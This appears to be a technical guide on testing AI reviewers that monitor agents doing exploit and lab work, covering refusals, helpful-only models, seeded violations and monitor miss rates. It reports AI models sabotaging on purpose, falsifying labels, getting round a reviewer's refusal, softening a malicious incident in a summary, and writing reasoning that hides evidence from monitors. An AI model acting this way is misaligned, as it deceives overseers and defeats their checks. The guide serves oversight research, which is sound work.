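To measure how well a model separates safe requests from risky ones, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

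*J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused*

Grok has the highest J, at 0.787, and Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.234. J is a reasonable measure for a public assistant, which ought to refuse some requests. But a reviewer has to read everything, and a high J can reflect refusals that would make a model useless as a reviewer. Gemini's J is only 0.13, yet it would probably be the better reviewer of the two, because it engages with most dual-use material.

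Upgrading a reviewer to a newer model can also make it refuse material it used to read. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice that share, while both refused every dual-use prompt. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same kind of reason, which suggests that a filter around the model produced them. If so, approved access might remove many of these refusals without changing the model.

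Other evidence is more reassuring. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 144 harmless scientific questions, some of them on sensitive topics. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model answered 97.2% of them as expected, and the comparison models scored between 97.7% and 100%. SecureBio asked scientific questions, while RefusalBench asked for design protocols, which probably explains much of the difference. Reviewing someone else's protocol falls somewhere between the two, and a laboratory would have to test directly whether a model will do it.

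### How much skill a weaker reviewer lacks

In biology, a reviewer model's refusals may be a bigger obstacle than gaps in its knowledge. Weidener and colleagues cite the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. Other frontier models ranked between the 61st and 89th percentiles. These are older models that an overseer might now consider weak enough to trust. But answering test questions is easier than noticing a step that doesn't belong in a long protocol.

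The gap looks wider in exploit work. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reports that Astra produced working exploits at a much higher rate than Sol, with far less text, and also used two previously unreported flaws. A weaker reviewer would have to recognise such a flaw from the code, with no public description for comparison.

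Reading an exploit may be easier than writing one, since the reviewer has the finished code and can see what happened when it ran. The closest evidence on reading comes from Wijk and colleagues, who used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also could not rule out that the agents had lied to them, which is a separate problem from lack of skill.

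### Six alternatives

If an ordinary trusted model can't review the material, the overseer can change the reviewer, the material or the question the reviewer is asked. Most jobs need more than one of these changes.

| Alternative | Cost | New risk | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower question about scope alone | A precise authorisation and good logs | Misses harm within the permitted scope | Targets, accounts and recipients in every session |
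| Conventional analysis tools | Little per session, but someone must maintain the rules | Find only what somebody thought to look for | Large volumes and decisions within seconds |
| Summary without hazardous detail | Someone or something has to read the original first | The summary can soften or omit the breach | Managers, and experts not cleared for the original |
| Specialist model | Vetted access and extra testing | Strong on exploits, possibly weaker at explaining them | Exploit code and malware |
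| Reviewer with refusals removed | Secure hosting and close control of accounts | A second hazardous model, which may also be gullible | Incident logs and material that other models refuse |
| Cleared human expert | Many hours of scarce time | Fatigue, and another person who holds the material | Irreversible actions, new techniques and disputed findings |

*Asking the reviewer a narrower question* can remove the need to read the dangerous part. The reviewer of the Pellworth test could receive a list of the files and settings that the agent changed on PAY-WEB, without the exploit, and say which changes the test didn't need. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight model that classifies text against whatever policy it receives, so PT-014 could serve as the policy. The model might be good enough to answer a question about scope, but OpenAI trained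 it without any extra biology or cybersecurity data, so there is no reason to expect it to judge an exploit as an expert would.

Rewording the task as a comparison of records may also reduce refusals, though this depends on the model. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused only 35% of the borderline prompts that asked for data-processing scripts, but all of those that asked for other kinds of work. GPT-5.5 did the opposite and refused 97% of scripting prompts across all three versions. If a harmful function has not yet run, a narrow question will also miss a *hidden payload*, which is an unrequested harmful function inside a requested deliverable.

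*Conventional tools* include text searches, programs that compare logs with lists, and software that examines code or monitors it as it runs. They don't refuse, and they return the same results for the same input. OpenAI used text searches to choose the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues. The first search, for signs of the intrusion, contributed to a set of about 285 transcripts. The second, for the message board's storage location, found 1,196, including some of the same transcripts. Neither search was faulty, but the first had a narrower target.

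A summary protects its readers from hazardous detail but makes them depend on whoever wrote it. In the Hugging Face case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The Sol agent that summarised the incident for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the submission was malicious. When they asked another Sol agent to check the summary, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the submission.

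Programs should therefore fill in each summary's host, account, change, time and clause from the logs. The summariser can explain these facts but not replace them. For a laboratory plan, the summary could give the strain, quantities, approval number and recipients but leave out the method. Someone who has read the originals should check a sample of summaries against them.

*A specialist model* solves much of the refusal problem in cyber work. OpenAI ran an internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of them in Daybreak Red, while the older GPT-5.5 Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2% in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, so Daybreak Blue may do little to help customers who use Sol to review advanced code. But the test measured requests to produce such material, and Sol may be more willing to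 review it.

GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to its reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed. That is a drawback in a reviewer, whose main product is its report. One solution is to have the specialist model answer factual questions about the code and have another reviewer compare the answers with what was authorised.

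*A cleared human expert* is someone with the right skills whom the client or the biosafety committee has allowed to see the material. Experts can phone the client, notice that a request makes no sense and take responsibility for a decision. But they can't read everything. A million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and many transcripts in the Hugging Face case were several times longer. Wijk and colleagues had models do most of the reading, and estimate that they still used about $400,000 of computing credit. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total includes analysis of the message board.

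### Removing a reviewer's refusals

The mildest way to reduce a reviewer's refusals is to switch off the classifiers around the model and leave the model itself unchanged, as OpenAI did for Wijk and colleagues, though the model may still refuse on its own. OpenAI also gave them a "rail-free" version of Sol for some of the work.

Developers can go further and train a *helpful-only model*, which is meant to comply with every request. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* examined five models with their refusals removed, three of them versions of Claude, and found problems that would matter in a reviewer:

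- Three of the five showed some misalignment. One sometimes advised users to commit crimes.
- The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful prompts.
- Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions. A reviewer with this habit might accept an agent's claim that a real server is simulated.
- The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly at arithmetic more often than the normal version, in a test where good results would hinder a goal that its instructions had set.

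The researchers reduced several of these problems by also training models on a written description of the character they should have. However, the models still tended to agree with delusions, and one version of the training made deliberate underperformance more common. A helpful-only model therefore needs to be tested separately before it reviews anything, even if the ordinary version has passed the same tests.

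### Protecting a reviewer that will read anything

A reviewer that will read any exploit will probably also write one for anyone who can send it a request. A firm that keeps such a reviewer has in effect opened another tier with reduced safeguards. Engineers and security staff who were never vetted for the main tier may have access to this one, because everyone thinks of the reviewer as a safety tool.

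The firm should therefore control access to the reviewer at least as tightly as access to the agent. It should add further limits, because a reviewer's job is so much narrower:

- Only the reviewing software can send it material. Nobody has an open chat window to it.
- It can return a verdict, the relevant clause, line numbers and a short reason. The software rejects anything longer, including code.
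- It has no tools, no internet access and no connection to the agent under review. It treats everything in a transcript as evidence, never as instructions.
- Every request and reply goes into write-once storage, and someone checks for requests that don't match a job.

Removing the tools makes the reviewer less capable, since it can't run an exploit to see what the code does. A separate sandbox can run the code and return the results to the reviewer.

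If the reviewer is a private helpful-only model, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) need strong protection, because a thief could run it without any limits. With GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, the main things to protect are the case files, which contain working exploits and clients' passwords. Hosting the model locally keeps these files away from an outside provider, which Hugging Face counted as a second benefit of its choice, but the firm then has to protect them itself.

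### Choosing by domain, stakes and speed

The tester or laboratory can settle most of the choice before the job starts.

1. **Test the candidates.** Give each reviewer harmless past work from the same field, with the instructions it will use on the job. Count refusals and false alarms, and ask the factual questions. If a reviewer refuses none of *n* samples, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 10% after 30 samples and 3% after 100. Repeat the test after every model update and keep counting during the job, as Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to do.
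2. **Automate the simple checks.** Let programs compare every target, account, time, quantity and recipient with the authorisation. Use a model for the questions about scope that a program can't answer.
3. **Match the reader to the domain.** For exploit code, start with a specialist model or one with its classifiers switched off. For biology, start with a model that has passed the refusal test on similar protocols, and have a biologist read any plan that changes the approved work.
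4. **Raise the standard with the stakes.** If an action could reach outsiders, damage a live system or prove hard to undo, a cleared expert should approve it. The same applies to any biology plan that involves a regulated pathogen or toxin.
5. **Decide what can wait.** If the agent needs an answer within seconds, rely on the programs and block whatever they can't settle. A laboratory plan can usually wait for an expert. During an attack there may be no time to apply for access, so a security team should have a reviewer without refusals tested and ready beforehand.
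6. **Pass refusals on.** Mark the item "not reviewed" and send it to a different reviewer, then to a person if that one refuses too. Rewording the question is fine, but hiding part of the material to get an answer means that nobody has reviewed that part.

The programs and a specialist model are probably enough to review an exploit that Pellworth's agent runs in a replica. Before anyone runs the same exploit on the live PAY-WEB, a cleared expert should read it too. The fluorescent protein plan needs a check against the approved list, and a biologist should review it if anything has changed. If no available reviewer can read what a job will produce, the tester should narrow the job until one can, or do that part without the agent.

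## Testing an AI reviewer that is not itself trusted

A model that can follow a new exploit line by line is probably about as capable as the model that wrote it, so the overseer has little more reason to trust the reviewer than to trust the agent. People can't review everything themselves, because agents produce too much output.

An older model isn't necessarily a trustworthy reviewer. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor when it measured how well a monitor could follow GPT-6 Astra's work. Sol is the weaker model, which is normally a reason to trust it more, but it behaved worse than Astra in several of OpenAI's tests. In one test, after an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did.

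When the job is to write attack code, approving it doesn't show that the reviewer has failed. The overseer therefore needs cases where somebody already knows the right verdict, and has to count how often the reviewer reaches it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, use two measures:

*miss rate = violations approved ÷ all violations*

*false-alarm rate = legitimate cases flagged ÷ all legitimate cases*

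One study tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, half of them violations. Models that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54). A single accuracy score would hide this trade-off, so the overseer should record both rates.

### Cases labelled by experts

The testing firm can start with past sessions. Two experienced testers independently read each transcript alongside its authorisation and either pass it or name the clause the agent broke. Their verdicts become the answer key for testing the AI reviewer.

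Experts may disagree more than the firm expects. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked three language-technology researchers to compare 400 pairs of AI answers without knowing which model wrote them. One researcher's labels failed the quality criteria. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Their disagreements may partly reflect taste. Two testers should agree far more often about scope, because whether a login used a listed account is a matter of fact. If they don't, the authorisation probably needs clearer wording.

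For the hardest of their three categories, Yang and colleagues counted a case as a violation only if two experts agreed, and they dropped cases without a clear answer. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than daily work. The firm can keep its disputed cases in a separate set, leave them out of both rates, and check whether the reviewer reports them as unclear.

The experts will also overlook some breaches, so whenever the reviewer disagrees with a label, someone should reread the case to check whether the reviewer is right.

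The reviewer should be tested with the same instructions it will use in deployment. Yang and colleagues found that when models were asked to quote evidence for each alarm, they missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised far more false alarms. They suggest that models overinterpret alarming text when it is easy to quote. Sessions in a reduced-safeguard tier contain a lot of such text.

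### The same exploit under two authorisations

If most violations in a set of labelled cases happen to contain more dangerous-looking code than the legitimate sessions, a reviewer can score well just by reacting to that code. Matched pairs prevent this. Yang and colleagues built some of their pairs by supplying both secure and insecure code for the same programming task. To test a scope reviewer, the firm should instead keep the code the same and change the authorisation.

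Suppose a transcript shows Pellworth's agent running an exploit on PAY-DB at 21:00. In one version of the case, the reviewer receives PT-014 as written, and in the other it receives a copy whose clause 3 lists only PAY-WEB. The exploit is equally dangerous in both versions, but it is a breach only in the second.

The table gives invented results for two reviewers on 100 such pairs.

| Verdicts on a pair | Likely explanation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
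|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the unauthorised version | It compares the actions with the authorisation | 88 | 15 |
| Flags both versions | It reacts to the exploit | 2 | 75 |
| Approves both versions | It ignores the authorisation or can't follow the transcript | 9 | 10 |
| Flags only the authorised version | It misread the authorisation or guessed | 1 | 0 |

Reviewers A and B each flag 90 of the 100 unauthorised versions, so they would score the same on a test containing only those versions. But A also flags 3 legitimate versions, while B flags 75.

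The two versions in each pair should differ in one detail, such as the target, the account, the permitted hours or the person who approved an amendment. The reviewer should see them in separate conversations so that it can't find the answer by comparing them. For the fluorescent protein plan, one version might have a valid biosafety approval and the other an approval that expired the day before.

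Pairs like these test whether the reviewer reads the authorisation. They only weakly test whether it can spot subtle breaches, because the action in question is usually easy to see.

### Seeded violations in ordinary work

Daily review involves long transcripts and very few breaches. A *seeded violation* is a known breach of scope placed in test data to see whether a reviewer catches it. Mixing seeded violations into ordinary sessions tests the reviewer under conditions close to those of daily review.

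For rare and serious breaches, seeded test cases may be the only test available. OpenAI's monitor reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. It has assigned that level only by mistake or in synthetic tests of the monitor. Without those tests, OpenAI would have no evidence that the monitor can recognise such a plan.

How a seed reaches the reviewer can change the result. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions, presented either as material from a user in a new conversation or as something the model itself had just done. The models often rated actions as safer or more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. In one experiment, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that carried out a malicious instruction planted in the files when the change appeared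 to be its own.

The bias also made the models worse at telling good work from bad. In a new conversation, a monitor had a 99% chance of rating a working code change above a broken one. When the model wrote the change and rated it in the same response, the chance fell to 89%. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, and letting it reason for longer did not reliably help.

If the firm asks the agent at the end of a session whether it stayed in scope, the answer should therefore never count as a review. The reviewer should receive the transcript in a new conversation, even if the reviewer and the agent are the same model.

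Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when a person or another model had. A test built only from actions by people or other models can therefore make a reviewer look better than it will be in use, so some seeds should come from the agent's own model. One harmless way to get them is to let the agent work in a replica network under a broad authorisation, then give the reviewer a narrower one. The transcript will contain real actions that break the narrower authorisation, even though the agent did nothing wrong. These seeds are probably easier to catch than a deliberate breach because the agent had no reason to hide anything, so a human expert should add some harder ones.

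Running the seeds takes some care:

- A register that neither the agent nor the reviewer can read lists each seed, the clause it breaks and the expected verdict.
- Seeds use invented hosts, accounts and data, so a copied transcript gives nobody access to anything.
- The person handling alerts records a decision before checking the register, but checks it before phoning the client.
- The firm leaves seeds out when it calculates what share of alerts are real.

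The last rule matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the firm adds 100 seeds to the invented tier of 10,000 sessions, and the reviewer catches 80 of them. Staff would see about 188 alerts, 88 of them correct, and might conclude that nearly half of all alerts are worth reading. Without the seeds, only 8 of about 108 alerts are correct, or just over 7%.

Seeded sessions also need to look like ordinary work, since a reviewer that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI tested the realism of simulated coding sessions by giving Sol a real session and a simulated continuation by Astra, and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The firm testing the reviewer can run the same comparison on seeded and ordinary sessions, using a different model from the reviewer to judge them.

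### What 300 catches out of 300 can prove

A reviewer that catches all 300 seeded violations could still have a true miss rate above zero, because a reviewer that misses one violation in 200 on average will sometimes catch all 300.

If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of catching all *n* violations is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

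*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

With 300 catches out of 300, the upper bound on the reviewer's miss rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. A reviewer with a higher true miss rate would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. The chance that the true rate is below 1% also depends on how good the firm had reason to think the reviewer was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

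The bound rises quickly if the reviewer misses even one or two.

| Seeded violations | Upper bound after no misses | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A small test can easily miss a real problem. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a simulated research task that involved labelling data. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no falsification about 60% of the time. The bound of 1% would still be correct, but the perfect score would not prove that Astra was honest.

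The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, but a bound of 1% is much less reassuring there. A reviewer that raises no false alarms in 300 legitimate sessions could still flag up to 1% of legitimate sessions overall. In the invented tier, that is about 100 false alerts, compared with ten real breaches. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 legitimate sessions with no false alarms. Ordinary work can easily supply these sessions, provided that people have checked they are clean.

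The requirement that cases be *independent* is hard to meet. If an expert writes 30 breaches and a program turns each into ten versions with different names and addresses, the firm has 300 files. But a reviewer that catches one version of a breach will probably catch the other nine. If it always catches or misses all ten together, *n* is 30 and the bound is 10%.

The bound also covers only violations that resemble those in the test. Suppose all 300 seeds involve unlisted targets or accounts, and 10% of the violations in real work are of a kind that nobody tested, such as deceiving an outsider. The reviewer might miss every one of those. Its overall miss rate could then be as high as

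*0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%*

Spreading the seeds over more kinds of violation helps, but it weakens the evidence about each kind. With 50 seeds for each of six kinds, the bound on the miss rate for any one kind is 6%. Lowering each bound to 1% would take 1,800 seeds in total. A sensible compromise is to use most of the seeds on the kinds where a miss would do the most damage, such as the use of discovered credentials, and to have people or programs check the kinds with few seeds.

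Changing the instructions can also change the rate of false labels. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. A firm that tests its reviewer with one set of instructions and uses it with another can't rely on the bound from the test.

### Reviewers from other model families

Adding another reviewer helps only if it catches what the original reviewer misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 300 seeds, or 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about three seeds, or 1%. If the second misses 18 of the 30 that the first misses, both miss 6%. In general,

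*share both miss = share A misses × share of A's misses that B also misses*

Research on language models gives reason to expect their errors to overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed about 2 and 7 percentage points more often than others on the two leaderboards, respectively. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

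A more recent test, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These percentages can't go straight into the formula above because they describe which wrong answer a model picked, while a scope reviewer that misses a breach has only one way to be wrong. The firm has to measure the overlap itself by giving all its reviewers the same seeds.

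The law result suggests how to combine reviewers. Under a majority vote, one reviewer that notices a breach would lose to two that don't. It is safer to hold the work if any reviewer flags it and let a person decide, though this takes more time. If three reviewers each flag 1% of legitimate sessions and their false alarms never coincide, the hypothetical tier would produce about 300 false alerts, compared with 100 from one reviewer.

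Models also tend to favour work like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 medical questions and then rank the answers with the names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. When each family's two models judged their family's answers, the average gap was 1.27. That includes each model's judgements of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much a model favours the other model in its family.

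The obvious remedies did little to reduce the bias. Showing the judges who wrote each answer lowered it from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, and removing the scoring criteria left it at 1.26. A judge could also score its own answers harshly and still favor them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of its competitors' answers. A review by physicians is unfinished, so Ansari and colleagues can show that judges assess their own answers differently than other judges do, but not which assessments are right.

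Awuni and colleagues separated judges' bias towards their own model family from bias towards their own text by having no judge rate its own text. In four older families of open-weight models, judges supported their family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than outside judges did. Much of the effect correlated with how predictable the wording was to the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Awuni and colleagues found a small bias in Llama, so the result seems to depend on the model version and the method.

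All of these rankings involve judgements of quality, whereas a scope reviewer mostly checks facts. A model that prefers a related model's writing may still notice a login with the wrong account. The risk of bias is greater when the reviewer has to judge whether a step was reasonable, such as whether an exploit needed to read a particular file. Giving the reviewer a plain list of hosts, accounts and changes, without the agent's own wording, may reduce the bias, but none of these experiments tested that.

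Pellworth's testing firm should therefore treat approval by a model from the agent's own family as weaker evidence than approval by an equally skilled model from another company. It can still use the same-family model to raise alarms, because favouritism makes a reviewer too lenient, so any alarm it does raise deserves attention. An outside model may refuse the material, and using one gives another company access to the client's secrets. Two capable models may also miss the same problems, even if they come from different companies, so a log comparison or a human expert often adds more than a third model would.

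### Repeating the tests after every update

An update can improve a reviewer's overall score while making it much worse at catching one kind of violation. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise safety and permission violations in code. Its miss rate on those violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the task it was written for rose to 86%. A firm that retested the model only on safety and permission violations would have seen a perfect score and missed the decline.

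The firm should give the old and new versions of the reviewer the same cases and list every verdict that changes. Suppose the old version caught 285 of 300 seeds and the new one catches 288. The new version might catch 14 seeds that the old one missed and miss 11 that the old one caught, which the totals wouldn't show. If nine of those 11 involve discovered passwords, the firm shouldn't use the new version on Pellworth's job, where clause 5 forbids using such passwords.

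The same test is needed after any change to the reviewer's instructions or to the software that prepares transcripts, and for each new version of the agent. OpenAI used the same monitor for Astra and Sol, and found Astra harder to follow at most lengths of output.

Retesting takes little work once experts have labelled the cases, but the cases become less useful with reuse. If the firm keeps adjusting the instructions until the reviewer passes, the score partly reflects tuning to those cases. The firm should replace some cases each time and reserve others for a final check. The old version should stay in use until the new one passes. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, work that needs a model's judgement has to wait for a person to review it.

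### When written reasoning reveals less

Many monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra's reasoning is less dependable for this than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write less and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. The difference appeared even when nobody had told Astra to avoid detection, though it narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

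A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement came from a test in which Astra hid a breach less skilfully than Sol did, so the improvement may not last. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

Customers may have little reasoning to examine. When AISI tested Astra through the interface customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs, according to OpenAI's system card.

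The reviewer should therefore give more weight to evidence from actions and effects than to what the agent writes about them. It should still read the agent's reasoning, because in OpenAI's tests monitors that could see the reasoning did much better than those limited to actions. But it should use that reasoning only to raise suspicion, not to lower it. If the agent writes that it plans to use somebody else's password, that is grounds for an alert. If it writes that the password was part of the job, the reviewer still has to check clause 5 and the login records.

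A reviewer often can't tell from actions alone whether an agent broke a rule by mistake or on purpose. A scope reviewer doesn't need to, since a login with an unlisted account is a breach whatever the reason. The agent's intention matters more when people decide how to respond.

The firm can test whether its reviewer follows this rule by running each case twice, with and without the agent's reasoning. Some cases should pair logs that show a breach with a sincere but mistaken explanation, such as a claim that a real server is simulated. If the reviewer approves more breaches when it can see the explanation, it is relying on the agent's account of what happened.

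The reviewer's explanations also need to be checked. A paragraph on why an exploit is acceptable proves very little, so the reviewer should also state facts that a program can compare with the logs. For one session, it might report that the agent connected to PAY-WEB and PAY-DB, logged in as pt-clerk, and changed the records of employees 9001 and 9002. If the logs include a connection to a third host, the review has failed, whatever its verdict. This check works on every session, so it can expose a careless reviewer long before the next round of seeds. It can't show that the reviewer drew the right conclusion from correct facts. A flag from an untrusted reviewer is therefore enough to hold the agent's work, but the reviewer's approval alone should never release an exploit for use on the live PAY-WEB.

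## Checking exploit code for functions nobody requested

Before anyone runs an exploit on the live PAY-WEB, the testing firm needs to know everything the exploit does. Pellworth has ordered code that breaks into its payroll application, so the reviewer has to distinguish the harm Pellworth ordered from any harm somebody added.

Penetration testers already faced this problem before AI agents did, because they often download exploits that strangers have published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and some of those exploits also attack the tester. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) point out that ordinary malware detection would class every exploit as malicious, so a useful check has to look for code that does "something extra". They estimate that about 2.5% of some 20,400 exploit collections on GitHub are likely to be malicious.

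### Payloads, weakened work and mistakes

An exploit with a hidden payload might change a pay record, as ordered, but also copy the staff table. An agent might also deliberately weaken its work. It finds a way into PAY-WEB but hands over an exploit that fails, or omits the flaw from its report, and Pellworth leaves the flaw open. An honest mistake can look like either of these. A line left over from an earlier experiment may contact a machine that the finished exploit doesn't need, and a typo may stop the exploit from working.

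The agent may also have copied the fault from somebody else. Robin The's *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (2026) found that, of more than 93,000 exploit collections, most were copies of others, and GitHub doesn't vet them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives another example, in which a company's code contains planted instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test.

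The firm should hold the exploit in all of these cases, but its next step depends on how the function got there. If it was a mistake, the firm can correct the file and test it again. If the agent added the function deliberately, the firm can no longer rely on the agent's other work and has to recheck it. If the function came from a copied component, the firm should search its other deliverables for the same component.

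### Writing the specification first

PT-014, the payroll authorisation, sets limits for a whole week of testing. A single exploit needs far fewer permissions, so the lead tester writes a shorter list for each one. For a flaw that lets a clerk change other people's pay, the list has three effects:

1. The exploit sends requests to PAY-WEB on port 443, logged in as pt-clerk.
2. The monthly pay of test employee 9003 rises by £1.
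3. One result file appears in the evidence folder.

The tester should write this list before seeing the code, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the code does as intended. OpenAI's guide similarly recommends that companies record the expected effect of each tool an agent uses in advance, and review any lasting effects when the task ends.

The specification should also require the agent to deliver the exploit as short, readable source code. This is realistic, since half of the collections that El Yadmani and colleagues measured contained 414 lines of code or fewer, although the largest had more than 28 million. The tester should supply the target's address when running the exploit, so the code doesn't need to contain any internet address. El Yadmani and colleagues treat a fixed public address in an exploit as a strong warning sign, because its author can't know which system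 a tester will attack.

A test of AI reviewers shows why the firm should insist on source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source server programs, then compiled the programs into machine instructions. AI agents searched for the backdoors with standard analysis tools but without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of tasks, even though a skilled person could have found the backdoors fairly easily. Models also reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time.

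In *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Quesma, which built the test, later listed a GPT-5.2 model that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The test has only 33 tasks, and newer models would probably do better. But a testing firm that receives the source code can avoid most of the difficulty of working from machine code.

### Accounting for every component

Most programs rely on *dependencies*, which are code that somebody else wrote. The firm should require the agent to *pin* each one by giving its exact version and a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise the firm might review one version and run another.

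Installing a dependency can be enough to cause harm. npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, lets a package run scripts automatically during installation, with all the user's permissions. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2.2% of npm packages have such scripts, compared with 81.6% of the malicious packages in its dataset. The firm should therefore install everything inside the replica and start recording before installation.

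The reviewer then lists every file and dependency, with its origin, its version and the specified effect that needs it. The reviewer removes anything that serves none of the three effects, including harmless extras, because each one is more code to read. An average npm package relies on 79 third-party packages, so an exploit that imports one package may bring in far more code than the agent wrote. The agent can often write the few lines it needs instead.

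OpenAI's guide advises companies to prefer components with known reviewers over unvetted downloads, and warns that scanning doesn't replace knowing where a component came from.

### What tools and people catch

Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table gives results for four of the tools, including one that they ran in two ways. The last column is calculated from their counts.

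| Tool | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Looks for functions that could do harm | 98.7% | 86% |
| Packj, running the code | Also records what the package does | 95.5% | 64% |
| GuardDog | Follows sensitive data through the code | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
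| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware and the package's stated purpose | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Packj flagged most harmless packages because harmless and malicious software use the same functions. Code that starts another program may be compiling a file or giving an attacker access. Running the packages didn't solve this problem, probably because Packj had no list of what each package was supposed to do.

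SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same underlying model, so the large gap between them comes from what each system gave the model. SocketAI also told the model to challenge its own findings, which led it to withdraw correct ones. A reviewer given the specification has an advantage similar to IntelGuard's, though the experiment didn't test the effect of the stated purpose separately from that of the known malware examples.

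These catch rates would probably be lower for a capable agent that means to hide something, because 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to avoid detection. False-alarm rates also vary with the code being checked. In *CHASE* (2026), GuardDog flagged 206 of 2,500 harmless Python packages (about 8%) because they contained code that started other harmless programs. An AI agent that examined the packages step by step flagged 2 of 2,475, and typically took about four and a half minutes per package.

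False alarms are far more common with exploits. El Yadmani and colleagues took a random sample of 367 exploit collections that their tool had marked for inspection and sent the compiled files and web addresses in them to VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners. VirusTotal flagged 172 files as malicious, but an analyst with more than eight years' experience confirmed only 16 of them (9%) as malicious. Many of the others were hacking tools or ordinary exploits, which a scanner should flag in such collections.

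The analyst also checked 100 collections that the tool had not marked and found nothing malicious. By the earlier rule of 3 ÷ *n*, up to 3% of unmarked collections could still be malicious. The study can't show how often the analyst was wrong, because it treated the analyst's judgement as the correct answer.

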